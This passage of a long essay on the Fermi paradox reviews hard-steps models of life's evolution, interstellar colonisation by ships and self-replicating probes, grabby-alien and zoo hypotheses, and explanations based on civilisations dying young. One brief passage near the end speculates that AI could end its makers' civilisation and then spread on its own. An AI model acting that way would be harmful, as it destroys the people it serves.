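Carter and Watson assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead fixed the number and estimated the difficulty. Their fullest model has four steps: life by 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells by 1.8 billion, sex by 1.2 billion and intelligence now. Each step has a constant but unknown chance of happening per year once the previous one has happened. They first treated every order of magnitude for the mean wait as equally probable, from the time bacteria take to divide up to 10 billion billion years. They then calculated how well each combination of mean waits explains the dates, counting only planets that complete all four steps in time.

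Without the dates, the model gave an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of completing all four steps. Adding the dates cut this to 0.03%. It also raised the probability that the chance is below one in 10^24 from 29% to 89%. If the chance is that low, we are probably alone in the observable universe.

The dates are good evidence that the chain is unlikely to finish, but they can't show how unlikely. They fit a mean wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a billion billion years, so the estimate of one in 10^24 depends mostly on the longest wait the model allows. If no step could have a mean wait above about 4 billion years, the four-step model would give even odds that the chance of finishing exceeds 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unrealistic. For example, if a step requires 50 independent yes-or-no features to come together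 by accident, the odds against it on each try are about 10^15 to one. But nobody knows whether any of the four steps happened that way, and natural selection can often assemble such features one at a time.

A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years. If its planets were as suitable as Earth for a hundred times as long, Wⁿ would raise their chance of completing all the steps by a factor of 10,000 with two steps and 10 billion with five. Since we orbit a yellow star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red-dwarf planets more than 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. This prediction treats us as typical of all observers who will ever live. It is much weaker if we count only observers who have lived so far, because the universe is only 13.8 billion years old and the longer lifetimes of red dwarfs have made little difference yet.

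Finding that any of the steps had happened twice independently would be better evidence. If biologists found life on Earth or Mars that was unrelated to ours, they could rule out extremely long waits for the first step, the origin of life.

### Early life and late intelligence

Life appeared soon after Earth became habitable, which suggests that the first step, the origin of life, was easy. A selection effect complicates this inference, because if the later steps take billions of years, only planets where life begins early will have observers. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, concluded that life's early start on Earth was consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life arising, and that the result depended mostly on prior assumptions.

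Kipping tried to reduce that dependence. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) treats the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence as two random events with unknown rates, both of which have to fit into a habitable window T. If both are slow, both dates fall at random within the window, and an early date for life is a piece of luck. If life starts quickly and only intelligence is slow, no such luck is needed. If the earliest evidence of life dates from a time t after the oceans formed, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least

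T / 2t

If Earth is habitable for 5.3 billion years in total, undisputed microfossils from 0.94 billion years after the oceans formed give odds of 2.8 to 1 that life starts quickly rather than slowly on Earth-like planets. Disputed carbon traces from 0.3 billion years after the oceans formed raise the odds to 8.7 to 1. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, used a newer estimate, from genetic comparisons, that the last common ancestor of all living things existed 4.2 billion years ago. This gives odds of 13 to 1, which stay at 10 to 1 or better even if Earth's remaining lifetime differs from the assumed value or an earlier civilisation existed as far back as 535 million years ago.

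These odds assume that quick and slow starts were initially equally plausible. Someone who thought a slow start 100 times more likely would still favour it by about 8 to 1. Brewer and colleagues also conclude that early life does not rule out pessimistic values. Kipping treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single random event. If that period included four hard steps, the same calculation would favour a quick start by only about 6 to 1, because life would have to begin earlier to leave time for them. Kipping adds that the genetic date may prove wrong, and that Earth-like conditions may themselves be rare.

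*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) argues that we should judge the evidence from the standpoint of Earth before life began, when it was an ordinary lifeless planet. On this view there is no selection effect, and the evidence favours a quick start to life by more than 10 to 1. This is hard to accept because, although Earth may have been ordinary then, we are considering it rather than some other lifeless planet only because life began here.

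Kipping found odds of just 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again if Earth's history were rerun. This is close to the ratio of 1.6 in the single-event example above, and for the same reason. The date when we evolved rules out fast evolution but hardly distinguishes a wait of a few billion years from one of a few trillion. A quick origin of life would therefore remove one candidate from the list of hard steps but give us little information about the others.

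### Steps that waited for oxygen

All these calculations assume that each step can happen as soon as the previous one is complete. Mills and colleagues deny this. Carter rejected quick evolution because he saw no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but they reply that there are several possible geological reasons.

Their main example is oxygen. For roughly the first half of Earth's history the air contained almost none. People can live permanently only where the air has more than about half its present oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88% of the present level. Oxygen reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, so for 91% of Earth's history neither humans nor fire-based industry could have existed. If the period available for a technological species began then and will end in a billion years, we arrived less than a third of the way through it.

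Mills and colleagues also question whether the steps were unique. Small lineages that repeated a step may have died out without trace. The ancestors of plants acquired the structures that carry out photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought that this had happened only once. Then they found that *Paulinella*, an amoeba, had done much the same with another bacterium about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them. In other cases the first lineage to succeed may have shut out later ones. Early photosynthetic bacteria, for instance, filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life could begin again.

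This is a good reason not to treat uniqueness as proof of improbability, but it isn't evidence that the steps were easy, because any lost lineages left no trace we could count. Mills and colleagues propose an alternative to the hard-steps model but do not claim to have refuted it, and their alternative works only if oxygen was likely to rise. Some models suggest that once bacteria released oxygen, it was bound to build up eventually. If the rise was instead a fluke, it was a geological hard step, and Carter's argument still applies.

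Carter had already considered this objection. He accepted that a purely physical delay would shorten the window and reduce the number of steps to one or two, but he thought it more plausible that living things caused the rise in oxygen, through steps already on his list. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a delay by allowing land vertebrates to evolve only after oxygen rose, about 800 million years ago, and intelligence only after those vertebrates appeared. Fast rates became more probable, but more than 60% of the probability remained on rates that would give intelligence less than one chance in 10^12. This result again depends on allowing for extremely long waits at the outset.

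The oxygen explanation also leaves a coincidence unexplained. If geology sets the pace, Earth took about 4 billion years to become suitable for us and has about 1 billion left, and it is unclear why those times should be so similar. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may have been slow and that other planets oxygenate sooner. The disagreement thus returns to the option Carter dismissed, a rough match between two unrelated processes. The more surprising someone finds such a match, the more reason they have to prefer hard steps.

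Telescopes may eventually settle part of the question. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. If photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard, most inhabited planets should have air like the early Earth's.

### Two thresholds instead of five steps

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, respond by shortening the list. They argue that the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language stand apart from the other transitions. These two are close to the pair Carter first proposed. In each, a system of symbols and the machinery that interprets it had to develop together. For example, genes specify the proteins that cells need to read genes, so neither is useful without the other. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that evolution can approach such an arrangement only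 along a narrow path, and that small disturbances push it off that path.

Unlike a list of unique events, this gives a reason why these two steps might be hard. But the narrow path is so far a conjecture about mathematical models, and nobody has measured how often evolution would reach it.

The timing also fits badly with the genetic code and language as the two hard steps. Two hard steps in a window of 5.5 billion years should fall, on average, after about 1.8 and 3.7 billion years. All known life shares essentially the same genetic code, so the code must be at least as old as the last common ancestor. If that organism lived 4.2 billion years ago, the first step took only about 0.2 billion years. The pair also implies a slow origin of life followed by a slow origin of intelligence, which Kipping finds 13 times less probable than a quick origin of life followed by a slow origin of intelligence.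 Language could still be a hard step, and our late appearance gives no reason to doubt it, but the genetic code is a weaker candidate now than when Carter proposed it.

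## The case that advanced civilisations would be visible

Earth's history leaves the rate at which civilisations arise uncertain by many powers of ten, but the lack of visitors may narrow it down. Hart argued that a single old civilisation with starships would have spread through the Galaxy long before humans evolved. If he is right, the absence of settlers on Earth is evidence about every civilisation that could have sent them.

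### Crossing the Galaxy

Hart first considered a ship travelling at a tenth of light speed, which would take 88 years to reach Sirius, one of the nearest stars. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of its mass as energy. If a third of that goes into the ship's motion, the ship needs 2.1 times its own mass in fuel to reach cruising speed. It must also carry the fuel for braking, which raises the total mass at departure to nearly ten times that of the empty ship. Hart thought this fuel requirement modest because hydrogen is cheap and abundant. To cope with the long journey, travellers could sleep in suspended animation, live for thousands of years, or raise several generations on board.

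He then supposed that we send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and that each colony later sends out expeditions of its own. Without pauses, the frontier would advance at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the wait between voyages were about as long as a voyage, the time would roughly double.

New colonies would probably need longer than that. The crossing time with stops is

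crossing time = distance / speed + number of stops × length of each stop

In Hart's 650,000 years, the frontier travels 65,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light. If it advances in hops of 10 light years, each hop takes 100 years and the frontier makes 6,500 stops.

| Pause at each stop | Time to cross 65,000 light years | Share of the Galaxy's 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650,000 years | 0.007% |
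| 100 years | 1.3 million years | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 7.2 million years | 0.07% |
| 10,000 years | 66 million years | 0.7% |
| 100,000 years | 650 million years | 6.5% |
| 1 million years | 6.5 billion years | 65% |

Once the pauses are much longer than the voyages, the speed of the ships hardly matters. A colony of 1,000 people that grew by 1% a year would reach a billion in about 1,400 years, and at 0.1% a year in about 14,000. Even with pauses that long, settlers would cross the Galaxy in under 100 million years. The average pause would have to be about 1.5 million years for the crossing to take as long as the age of the Galaxy. These estimates assume that colonies keep sending out new expeditions. Some models drop that assumption, and settlement stalls in them.

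Long pauses do weaken Hart's reply to people who think that extraterrestrials simply haven't arrived yet. He allowed 2 million years for the crossing and pointed out that the Galaxy is about 5,000 times older than that. If a travelling species is still on its way, it and humans appeared within the same 2 million years, after nearly 5,000 such periods in which no travelling species set out. That would be a remarkable coincidence. But if the crossing takes 650 million years, the Galaxy is only 15 times older, and the coincidence is no longer remarkable.

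### Machines that copy themselves

In 1980 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler considered self-replicating probes instead of colonists. These spacecraft would build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. Gray quotes his estimate that such probes could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years with the rockets of the time. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler put the figure at 100 million years, or a few million if they travelled at a tenth of light speed.

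His figures for slow rockets look too low. He estimates that a probe built with present technology would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, about 4.2 light years away. At that speed it would take about 620 million years to cover Hart's 65,000 light years, even without stopping. That is only about 6% of the Galaxy's age, so the argument still holds.

Copying removes most of the cost, because the builders pay for only one probe, or a few in case some fail, and asteroids around other stars supply the material for the rest. According to *More Recent Developments*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, Tipler claimed two further advantages. A probe that can build anything gives its owners the use of a whole star system's resources, and it can't become obsolete, because they can radio it the plans for newer devices. In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980)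 estimated that a probe that might be possible with a tenfold improvement in human technology would take about 1,000 years per generation. With pauses of that length, the crossing takes about 7 million years.

Tipler thought that almost any motive would be enough to launch a probe. A species looking for company would have to beam radio signals at many stars for thousands of years, whereas one probe would eventually reach all of them. Hart had already argued that explanations based on motive are weak because they must apply to every species at every stage of its history. A species that prefers contemplation to travel in one millennium may change its mind in the next. Even if 10,000 civilisations arose and 90% of them destroyed themselves, the absence of the other 1,000 would still need explaining.

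Gray objects that the machines would have to work for hundreds of millions of years and follow orders "without question or deviation or evolution". Errors that disable a probe matter little as long as each working probe leaves more than one working successor. Errors that change what the probes do are more serious, since they can build up over a line of thousands of copies. Other critics of Tipler suggested that some civilisations would build probes to hunt self-replicating ones. In 2019 simulations, the astronomer Duncan Forgan found that such predators generally would not reduce the number of probes much.

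### Launching to other galaxies

If probes can cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, they may also have had time to arrive from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send them, assuming that engineers will eventually be able to build self-replicating machines and automate any task.

"Eternity in Six Hours" (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a plan to dismantle Mercury that starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. The panels power machines that throw rock into space, where factories turn it into mirrors and collectors that orbit the Sun and beam more power back. The growing supply of energy speeds up the mining, and Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Half its material would make a Dyson swarm with reflecting surfaces about half a millimetre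 thick.

The swarm then powers launchers that accelerate the probes, so they carry fuel only for braking. Each delivers a 30-gram machine that rebuilds the whole industry at its destination. In the most energy-intensive version, 15-tonne fusion-powered probes leave at 80% of light speed, two for each of some 760 million galaxies. The launches use about six hours of the swarm's power, which gives the paper its title. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would take about 11,400 years of that power, still a short time for a civilisation that might last millions of years.

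The 30-gram figure is a guess that Armstrong and Sandberg base partly on acorns, but using the much heavier machine instead would barely change the conclusion. Dust between the galaxies could matter far more. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that sending 40 small probes to each galaxy would be enough for one to survive the longest trips. But the number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust, and ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They concede that it would then be hard to reach anything beyond the nearest galaxies, though slower probes would be at less risk.

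Launching probes directly to each target also limits copying errors. Two or three generations would be enough to reach every accessible star, compared with thousands if the probes moved from one star to the next. A civilisation could therefore keep much closer control over what its machines did.

Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated how many galaxies could have sent probes that would have reached us by now. They found about 2.6 million if the probes left 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if they left 5 billion years ago at 99% of light speed. They also think it unlikely that every civilisation in these galaxies would choose not to send probes, because a small group could launch its own, whether to spread its way of life or to escape its rulers. The rulers might send probes first to prevent this. Even a civilisation that preferred an empty universe might settle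 it before a rival could. Nobody can test these guesses about motives, but a single exception among millions of galaxies would be enough for probes to have reached us.

### Expanders that arrive soon after their light

If expansion is this easy, other civilisations may already be expanding but not have reached us yet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues modelled this possibility in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the region it controls, keeps other such civilisations from arising there, and lasts until another displaces it.

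Hanson and colleagues began with a puzzle about timing. If intelligence needs several hard steps, it is by far most likely to arise on planets around small, long-lived stars, and almost all civilisations should appear in the distant future. They calculate that more than 99% would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Grabby civilisations would explain why we are so early, because if they soon fill the universe, no civilisation can arise independently after that.

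The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues take six as a middle value for the number of hard steps, which determines how quickly the birth rate of grabby civilisations rises over time. They set the overall birth rate by treating our date as typical of the dates at which these civilisations start. They infer the speed of expansion from the fact that we see none of them in the sky.

The faster a civilisation expands, the less time we would have to see it before it arrived. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, if one started a billion light years away and expanded at a tenth of light speed, its light would reach us 9 billion years before its settlers did. At 75% of light speed the gap would be about 330 million years, and at 99% it would be 10 million. If grabby civilisations are common and we see none, they probably expand at a large fraction of light speed. Hanson and colleagues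 conclude that they already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

These numbers depend on our having appeared early, which is the puzzle the model is meant to solve. We may not be early if planets of small stars are poor places for life, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predicted, and there were also only one or two hard steps. The empty sky is also not evidence for the model, because Hanson and colleagues used it to set the expansion speed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without harvesting energy on the scale of a galaxy. If so, the empty sky rules out only expanding civilisations that are conspicuous.

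### Filling half the universe

Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) uses fewer assumptions. Its model includes no hard steps and does not require expansion to be visible. The three parameters are how often civilisations in a typical galaxy launch an expansion, how fast it travels, and the earliest possible launch date. Any galaxy that an expansion reaches counts as permanently filled, and expansion then spreads from it at the same speed.

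A galaxy stays empty only if none of its own civilisations launches an expansion and none arrives from elsewhere. Let A be the average number of launches in the galaxy since the starting date, and B the average number of launches elsewhere that were early enough and close enough to have reached it. If launches occur at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−(A + B)), so

share of galaxies filled = 1 − exp(−(A + B))

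To find B, Kipping takes each possible launch date, works out the volume of space from which a front launched then could have arrived by now, multiplies it by the density of galaxies and the launch rate, and adds up the results for all dates. He also allows for the expansion of the universe, which slows the fronts' progress between galaxies.

A rough estimate shows why so few launches are needed. Suppose an expansion began 9.3 billion years ago at a tenth of light speed. In a universe that did not expand, it would now fill a sphere with a radius of 930 million light years, which would contain about a million galaxies at the density Kipping uses. Later launches would have covered less space. In the real universe, on the other hand, galaxies were closer together when the early fronts set out, so those fronts passed more of them. Kipping's full calculation gives these results for the point at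 which half the universe is filled:

| Speed | Earliest launches | Galaxies per launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of light speed | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 million |
| 0.1 of light speed | 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang | 240,000 |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang | 1 billion |

The earlier starting date allows as much time for evolution as it took on Earth. The later one adds 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form, because the oldest known rocky planets are about 11 billion years old. Raising the speed tenfold matters far more than changing the starting date, because it multiplies the volume each launch can cover by a thousand.

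One launch per million galaxies is about one per 100 quadrillion stars. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9% of the universe, and raising the launch rate only about 460-fold takes the universe from 1% filled to 99%. Plausible birth rates for civilisations span a far wider range than this, so a half-filled universe would be a coincidence, which Kipping compares to the fine-tuning of physical constants. However, people who live in an empty region can't simply assume that it is typical, so how much they can infer about the launch rate from its emptiness depends on the rules for reasoning from our own existence.

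### What an empty region rules out

If the argument works, it shows that almost no one starts an unstoppable expansion. This is much weaker than Hart's conclusion that we are probably the first civilisation in the Galaxy. Kipping's launch rate is the number of civilisations per galaxy multiplied by the share that launch, and the argument limits only the product. If the limit is one launch per million galaxies, many combinations would be consistent with it:

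| Civilisations per galaxy so far | Largest share that can launch |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in every 1,000 galaxies | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in every million galaxies | All of them |

Someone who believes in thousands of civilisations per galaxy therefore has to explain why only one in billions of them would launch an expansion. If the explanation is a custom or a preference, it would have to be almost universal. A physical obstacle would not require any agreement, because if no machine can survive the journey or keep copying itself afterwards, no civilisation can expand. Armstrong and Sandberg object that such a limit would have to hold for every technology that any species invents, but a physical law would meet that requirement. The argument that advanced civilisations would be visible is therefore only as strong as the case that self-replicating probes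 can work.

Hanson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about civilisations that do not expand. Suppose each lasts a million years and some later become "grabby", meaning that they start to expand. We should expect even one other to have ever existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 become grabby, and one to be active now only if fewer than one in 10 million do. They call these chances "depressingly low" because our descendants would face them too.

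The argument also has little bearing on a Type II civilisation that encloses its own star and never leaves. It would never reach the Solar System, however long it lasted, so we could find it only by searching for its waste heat or other signs.

### Would a filled region have observers?

Kipping assumes that an expansion prevents new observers like us from evolving independently in any region it has filled, though it need not kill anything.

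This is plausible for settlers who want planets or raw materials. For most of its history Earth had nothing more complex than microbes, and anyone who settled it then would probably have prevented us from evolving. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) compares the machines to property developers, who ignore the small animals on a building site. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson expected expanders to overpower any less developed life they met.

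The assumption is weaker for probes sent to observe, make contact or keep rivals away. Tipler's probes would build copies from asteroids, and one sent to make contact would have a reason to leave a living planet alone. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that would hide in a star system and only stop others from using it. A reader of Centauri Dreams suggested that life on Earth may itself be the product of an earlier expansion that spread living cells. In that case, a filled region would contain observers who might not know how they got there.

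Kipping's limit counts only civilisations that don't spare young worlds, so a few that do would make little difference. If 90% of expansions spared young worlds, the permitted launch rate would rise tenfold, from one in a million galaxies to one in 100,000. If 99.9% did, it would rise to one in 1,000. The premise fails badly only if almost every expansion spares places like Earth, or if one that does arrives first and keeps the others out. In either case, another civilisation may already have reached the Solar System and be leaving us alone.

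### The zoo hypothesis

In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that advanced civilisations know about us but avoid contact, much as people leave a nature reserve undisturbed. In 1975 David Viewing independently suggested that we might live in a region of space "artificially preserved in a 'natural' state". Under this hypothesis, civilisations are common and can travel, and we have had no contact with them because they choose to leave us alone.

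In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, Crawford (2026) explains why some people think the Fermi paradox has so few possible answers. If every factor in the Drake equation except the lifetime of civilisations took its most optimistic value, about one civilisation would arise in the Galaxy each year, or 10 billion over its history. Even if each lasted only 1,000 years, so that the nearest was usually thousands of light years away, some should have visited the Solar System in the past 4.5 billion years. Yet no visitors have disrupted evolution on Earth. In 2024 Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch summed up the choice as "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological civilisations have been very rare or absent throughout the Galaxy's history.

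In his newer paper, Crawford leans towards "nothing". He argues that the zoo hypothesis fails if civilisations are common, because there is no reason to think they would all follow the same rule of leaving Earth alone. If 10 independent groups could reach Earth and each had a 99% chance of leaving it alone permanently, the chance that all did so would be 90%. With 1,000 groups, it would be about one in 23,000. The hypothesis is therefore most believable when few civilisations can reach us, although people usually propose it to defend the idea that there are many.

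A single early civilisation might avoid this problem by enforcing the rule on everyone else. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that the first to arrive could station probes throughout the region, programmed to stop later arrivals. The policy would need only one decision-maker, and the probes could keep following it after their builders had changed their minds or died out, which also answers Hart's objection that cultures change. But the probes would have to guard a vast number of stars for perhaps billions of years without a serious error, and defeat every challenger. Kipping adds that a single authority across the Galaxy looks contrived, given the Galaxy's size and the speed of light.

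The zoo hypothesis, that alien civilisations deliberately leave Earth alone, could explain why we have no visitors, but leaving us alone would not hide the waste heat of Type II civilisations around other stars. The civilisations avoiding us would also have to forbid structures that enclose stars within our view, disguise them, or do without them. They might not need many, since Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one enclosed star, or small collectors on planets in a dozen systems, could power probes to every star in the Galaxy.

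Hart complained in 1975 that no one had proposed a scientific test of the zoo hypothesis. Crawford now describes one, based on an idea that Alexey Arkhipov published in the 1990s. Industry in space produces debris, and starlight pushes the smallest grains out into interstellar space. A civilisation that could hide its ships and signals might still be unable to stop micron-sized grains of unusual alloys from drifting into the Solar System, where lunar soil could preserve them. If a careful search found none, that would put an upper limit on the number of spacefaring civilisations the Galaxy has ever had, including those that were hiding. Crawford also suggests looking at other living planets. If many have rich ecosystems and none shows any technology, somebody may be concealing it, but it could also be that complex life rarely evolves to develop technology.

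## The case that civilisations die young or stop spreading

Hart's argument depends on civilisations living long enough to build starships, and on their colonies continuing to send out more ships. If either condition almost always fails, intelligence could be common in the Galaxy and Earth would still have had no visitors.

### Early self-destruction

The idea that technological societies destroy themselves is about as old as the Drake equation. The German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published very pessimistic estimates of their lifetimes in the early 1960s. According to Newman and Sagan's *Galactic Civilizations* (1978), the Soviet astrophysicist Iosif Shklovskii argued in 1976 that the lack of visible engineering in the sky shows that very advanced civilisations do not exist. He thought that either something stops them from evolving or they inevitably destroy themselves early.

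Sagan (1963), in *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, estimated that one civilisation arises in the Galaxy every ten years. Each might destroy itself within 100 years of becoming able to communicate between stars, or it might learn to live with its weapons and probably last more than 100 million years. If every civilisation died early, fewer than ten would exist now, and if every one survived, more than 10 million would. Sagan guessed that a few per cent survive, which gave an average lifetime of 10 million years and a million civilisations today.

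He had no evidence for the few per cent, but his arithmetic shows how much the survivors raise the average lifetime. If 99 civilisations in 100 die after a century and the other lasts a billion years, the average is 10 million years. Most civilisations then die young, yet the Galaxy is full of old ones. Dying young can therefore explain the silence only if almost all civilisations do so.

### A limit of 5,000 years

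Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, tried to put a number on how short the lives must be. They assume that the Galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets, that each stays habitable for 5 billion years, and that each produces one civilisation in that time. A civilisation then arises every 5,000 years on average. If the typical one lasted longer than that, more than one would usually exist at once. The general rule is

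lifetime limit = 5 billion years / (habitable planets × share that produce a civilisation)

| Share of planets that produce a civilisation | Civilisations in 5 billion years | Lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 million | 5,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 500,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 million years |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 5 billion years |

Rahvar and Rouhani justify the first row by arguing that evolution tends towards complexity and so eventually produces an industrial species. The hard-steps models put the chance of that far below one in a million, and even at one in a million the limit would allow a civilisation to last as long as its planet stays habitable. We therefore can't tell from the limit whether civilisations are short-lived or rarely arise. The number of planets is also uncertain. Rahvar and Rouhani think anything from 100,000 to 10 million is plausible, which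 puts the limit in the first row between 50,000 years for the fewest planets and 500 years for the most.

Even on the most optimistic assumptions, a 5,000-year limit on a civilisation's lifetime is too strict, because it follows only if silence shows that no other civilisation exists today. But Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that two civilisations in the Galaxy would typically be some 20,000 light years apart, about 200,000 years' travel at a tenth of light speed. They accept that civilisations lasting up to about 100,000 years could easily miss each other. If civilisations lasted that long, 20 would exist at once.

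They wrongly add that signals from any civilisation that broadcast in the last 100,000 years should be reaching us now. From a star 1,000 light years away, we now receive only signals that left it 1,000 years ago. If the broadcasts stopped before then, the last of them has already passed us.

### How many would get through

The main objection to all such explanations is that the cause must stop almost every civilisation. Suppose 1,000 civilisations arise and 1% of them avoid destroying themselves. We should expect ten to survive, and the chance that none does is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. If a single survivor would have spread far enough for us to notice, the fact that we see none puts an upper limit on the share that survive.

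| Civilisations that arise | Expected survivors if 1% escape | Largest escape rate consistent with none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 3 in a billion |

The last row is roughly what Sagan's birth rate implies over the Galaxy's history. The more common intelligence is, the more reliably it must be destroyed to explain the Fermi paradox.

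A civilisation is most exposed between gaining the means to destroy itself and having settlements that could survive without the home planet. If this period lasts 300 years, 74% of civilisations would survive a constant risk of 0.1% a year, and 5% would survive a risk of 1% a year. For only three in a million to survive, the risk would have to be about 4.2% a year. At that rate, humans would have had only about a 3% chance of surviving the roughly 80 years since we developed nuclear weapons. That we did survive is only weak evidence that the risk is lower, because only survivors can make this calculation.

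The destruction must also be complete. Rahvar and Rouhani count a civilisation's fall to a pre-technological state as its end, but they list China, Greece, Egypt and Iran as civilisations that fell and later revived. If the people of a planet rebuilt after each collapse and had a 1% chance of reaching the stars each time, they would have about a 40% chance of succeeding within fifty attempts.

Someone who thinks civilisations die young can reply that the fates of the 1,000 civilisations are not independent, because they all discover the same physics and some discovery might be fatal to nearly everyone who makes it. Michael Garrett proposes that rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) could be such a discovery, if it ends civilisations before they can live on several planets. Sergey Ivliev discusses the idea in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. A shared danger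 would answer the objection only if it left no successor, because machines that destroyed their makers and outlived them could spread through the Galaxy themselves.

The objection is harder to answer when the explanation is that civilisations choose to stay at home. Extinction stops every group in a society at once, but a decision binds only those who agree with it. If 1,000 civilisations each contain 100 groups able to launch a ship, 100,000 groups could decide otherwise, and new ones form in every generation. The astronomer Jason Wright and colleagues gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the assumption that a whole species permanently shares one attitude. Several models therefore try to explain why Earth has had no visitors without making this assumption.

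### Limits to growth

Newman and Sagan argued that population growth is an obstacle every civilisation must face. A population that grows by a fixed percentage each year soon outgrows the space available, because even if its frontier moves at light speed, its territory grows only as the cube of time. They cite von Hoerner's calculation that at 2% growth a year, colonisation at light speed would relieve crowding for only about 500 years. Every long-lived society must therefore keep its population growth very low, so it settles new territory slowly.

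They modelled migration as diffusion, the way muskrats spread across a landscape. Each young muskrat sets off in a random direction, so the typical distance from the start grows only as the square root of the number of moves. Someone who takes 100 random steps typically ends up about 10 steps from the start. In their model, each planet fills up to a fixed capacity and sends out more emigrants as it becomes crowded. Only worlds on the frontier contribute to further expansion, since those behind it have full neighbours.

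In the 1978 version of Newman and Sagan's argument, settlers from the nearest civilisation could have reached Earth only if that civilisation lasted more than 30 million years, assuming population growth on each new planet. With zero growth, it would need 13 billion years. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) gives the threshold in the later published argument as about 3 million years. Newman and Sagan concluded that there are too many worlds to settle in the time any civilisation is likely to keep colonising.

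Newman and Sagan's model assumes that crowding drives migration and that migrants wander. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues reply that starships could hardly relieve overcrowding and that most human migrations had other causes. Settlers with telescopes could also choose empty worlds and fly straight to them. Newman and Sagan themselves suggest that nearby civilisations might come directly to Earth once they detect our radar and television.

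Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth uses up the resources a society depends on, so a fast-growing civilisation must either slow down or collapse. This could happen on one planet, across a planetary system or even after a civilisation had settled the whole Galaxy. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) supports the premise by citing the rapid growth of the world economy since the 1950s, which it treats as unsustainable. If the argument is right, our failure to detect aliens rules out only civilisations that expand quickly and survive. Slow-growing civilisations could still exist, and so could the remnants of collapsed ones. Haqq-Misra and Baum point to the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert as intelligent people whose population did not grow exponentially.

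Their premise is hard to dispute, but slow growth does not keep a civilisation at home for long. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues calculate that a single settled system would need only about 36 doublings to become 100 billion. If each system founded one more every 270 million years, the Galaxy would fill within 10 billion years, even if the population at every star stayed constant. Slow growth is therefore the explanation only if settlement is slower than almost any sustainability rule would require. Collapse is the stronger half of the proposal, but it must meet the same test as self-destruction and reach all the colonies.

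### Colonies that choose to stay at home

Landis dropped the assumption that everyone behaves alike in *The Fermi paradox* (1993), an early version of an article he published in 1998. He set out his model's rules in full in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Ships can reach only a few suitable stars from any one system. A new colony soon develops its own culture, independent of its parent. With probability P it settles every empty star within reach; otherwise it stays at home. No one can settle an occupied star.

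Physicists call this a percolation problem, after the way a liquid seeps through a porous solid. The outcome depends on whether P is above or below a critical value, which is about 0.311 on a cubic grid where each star has six neighbours.

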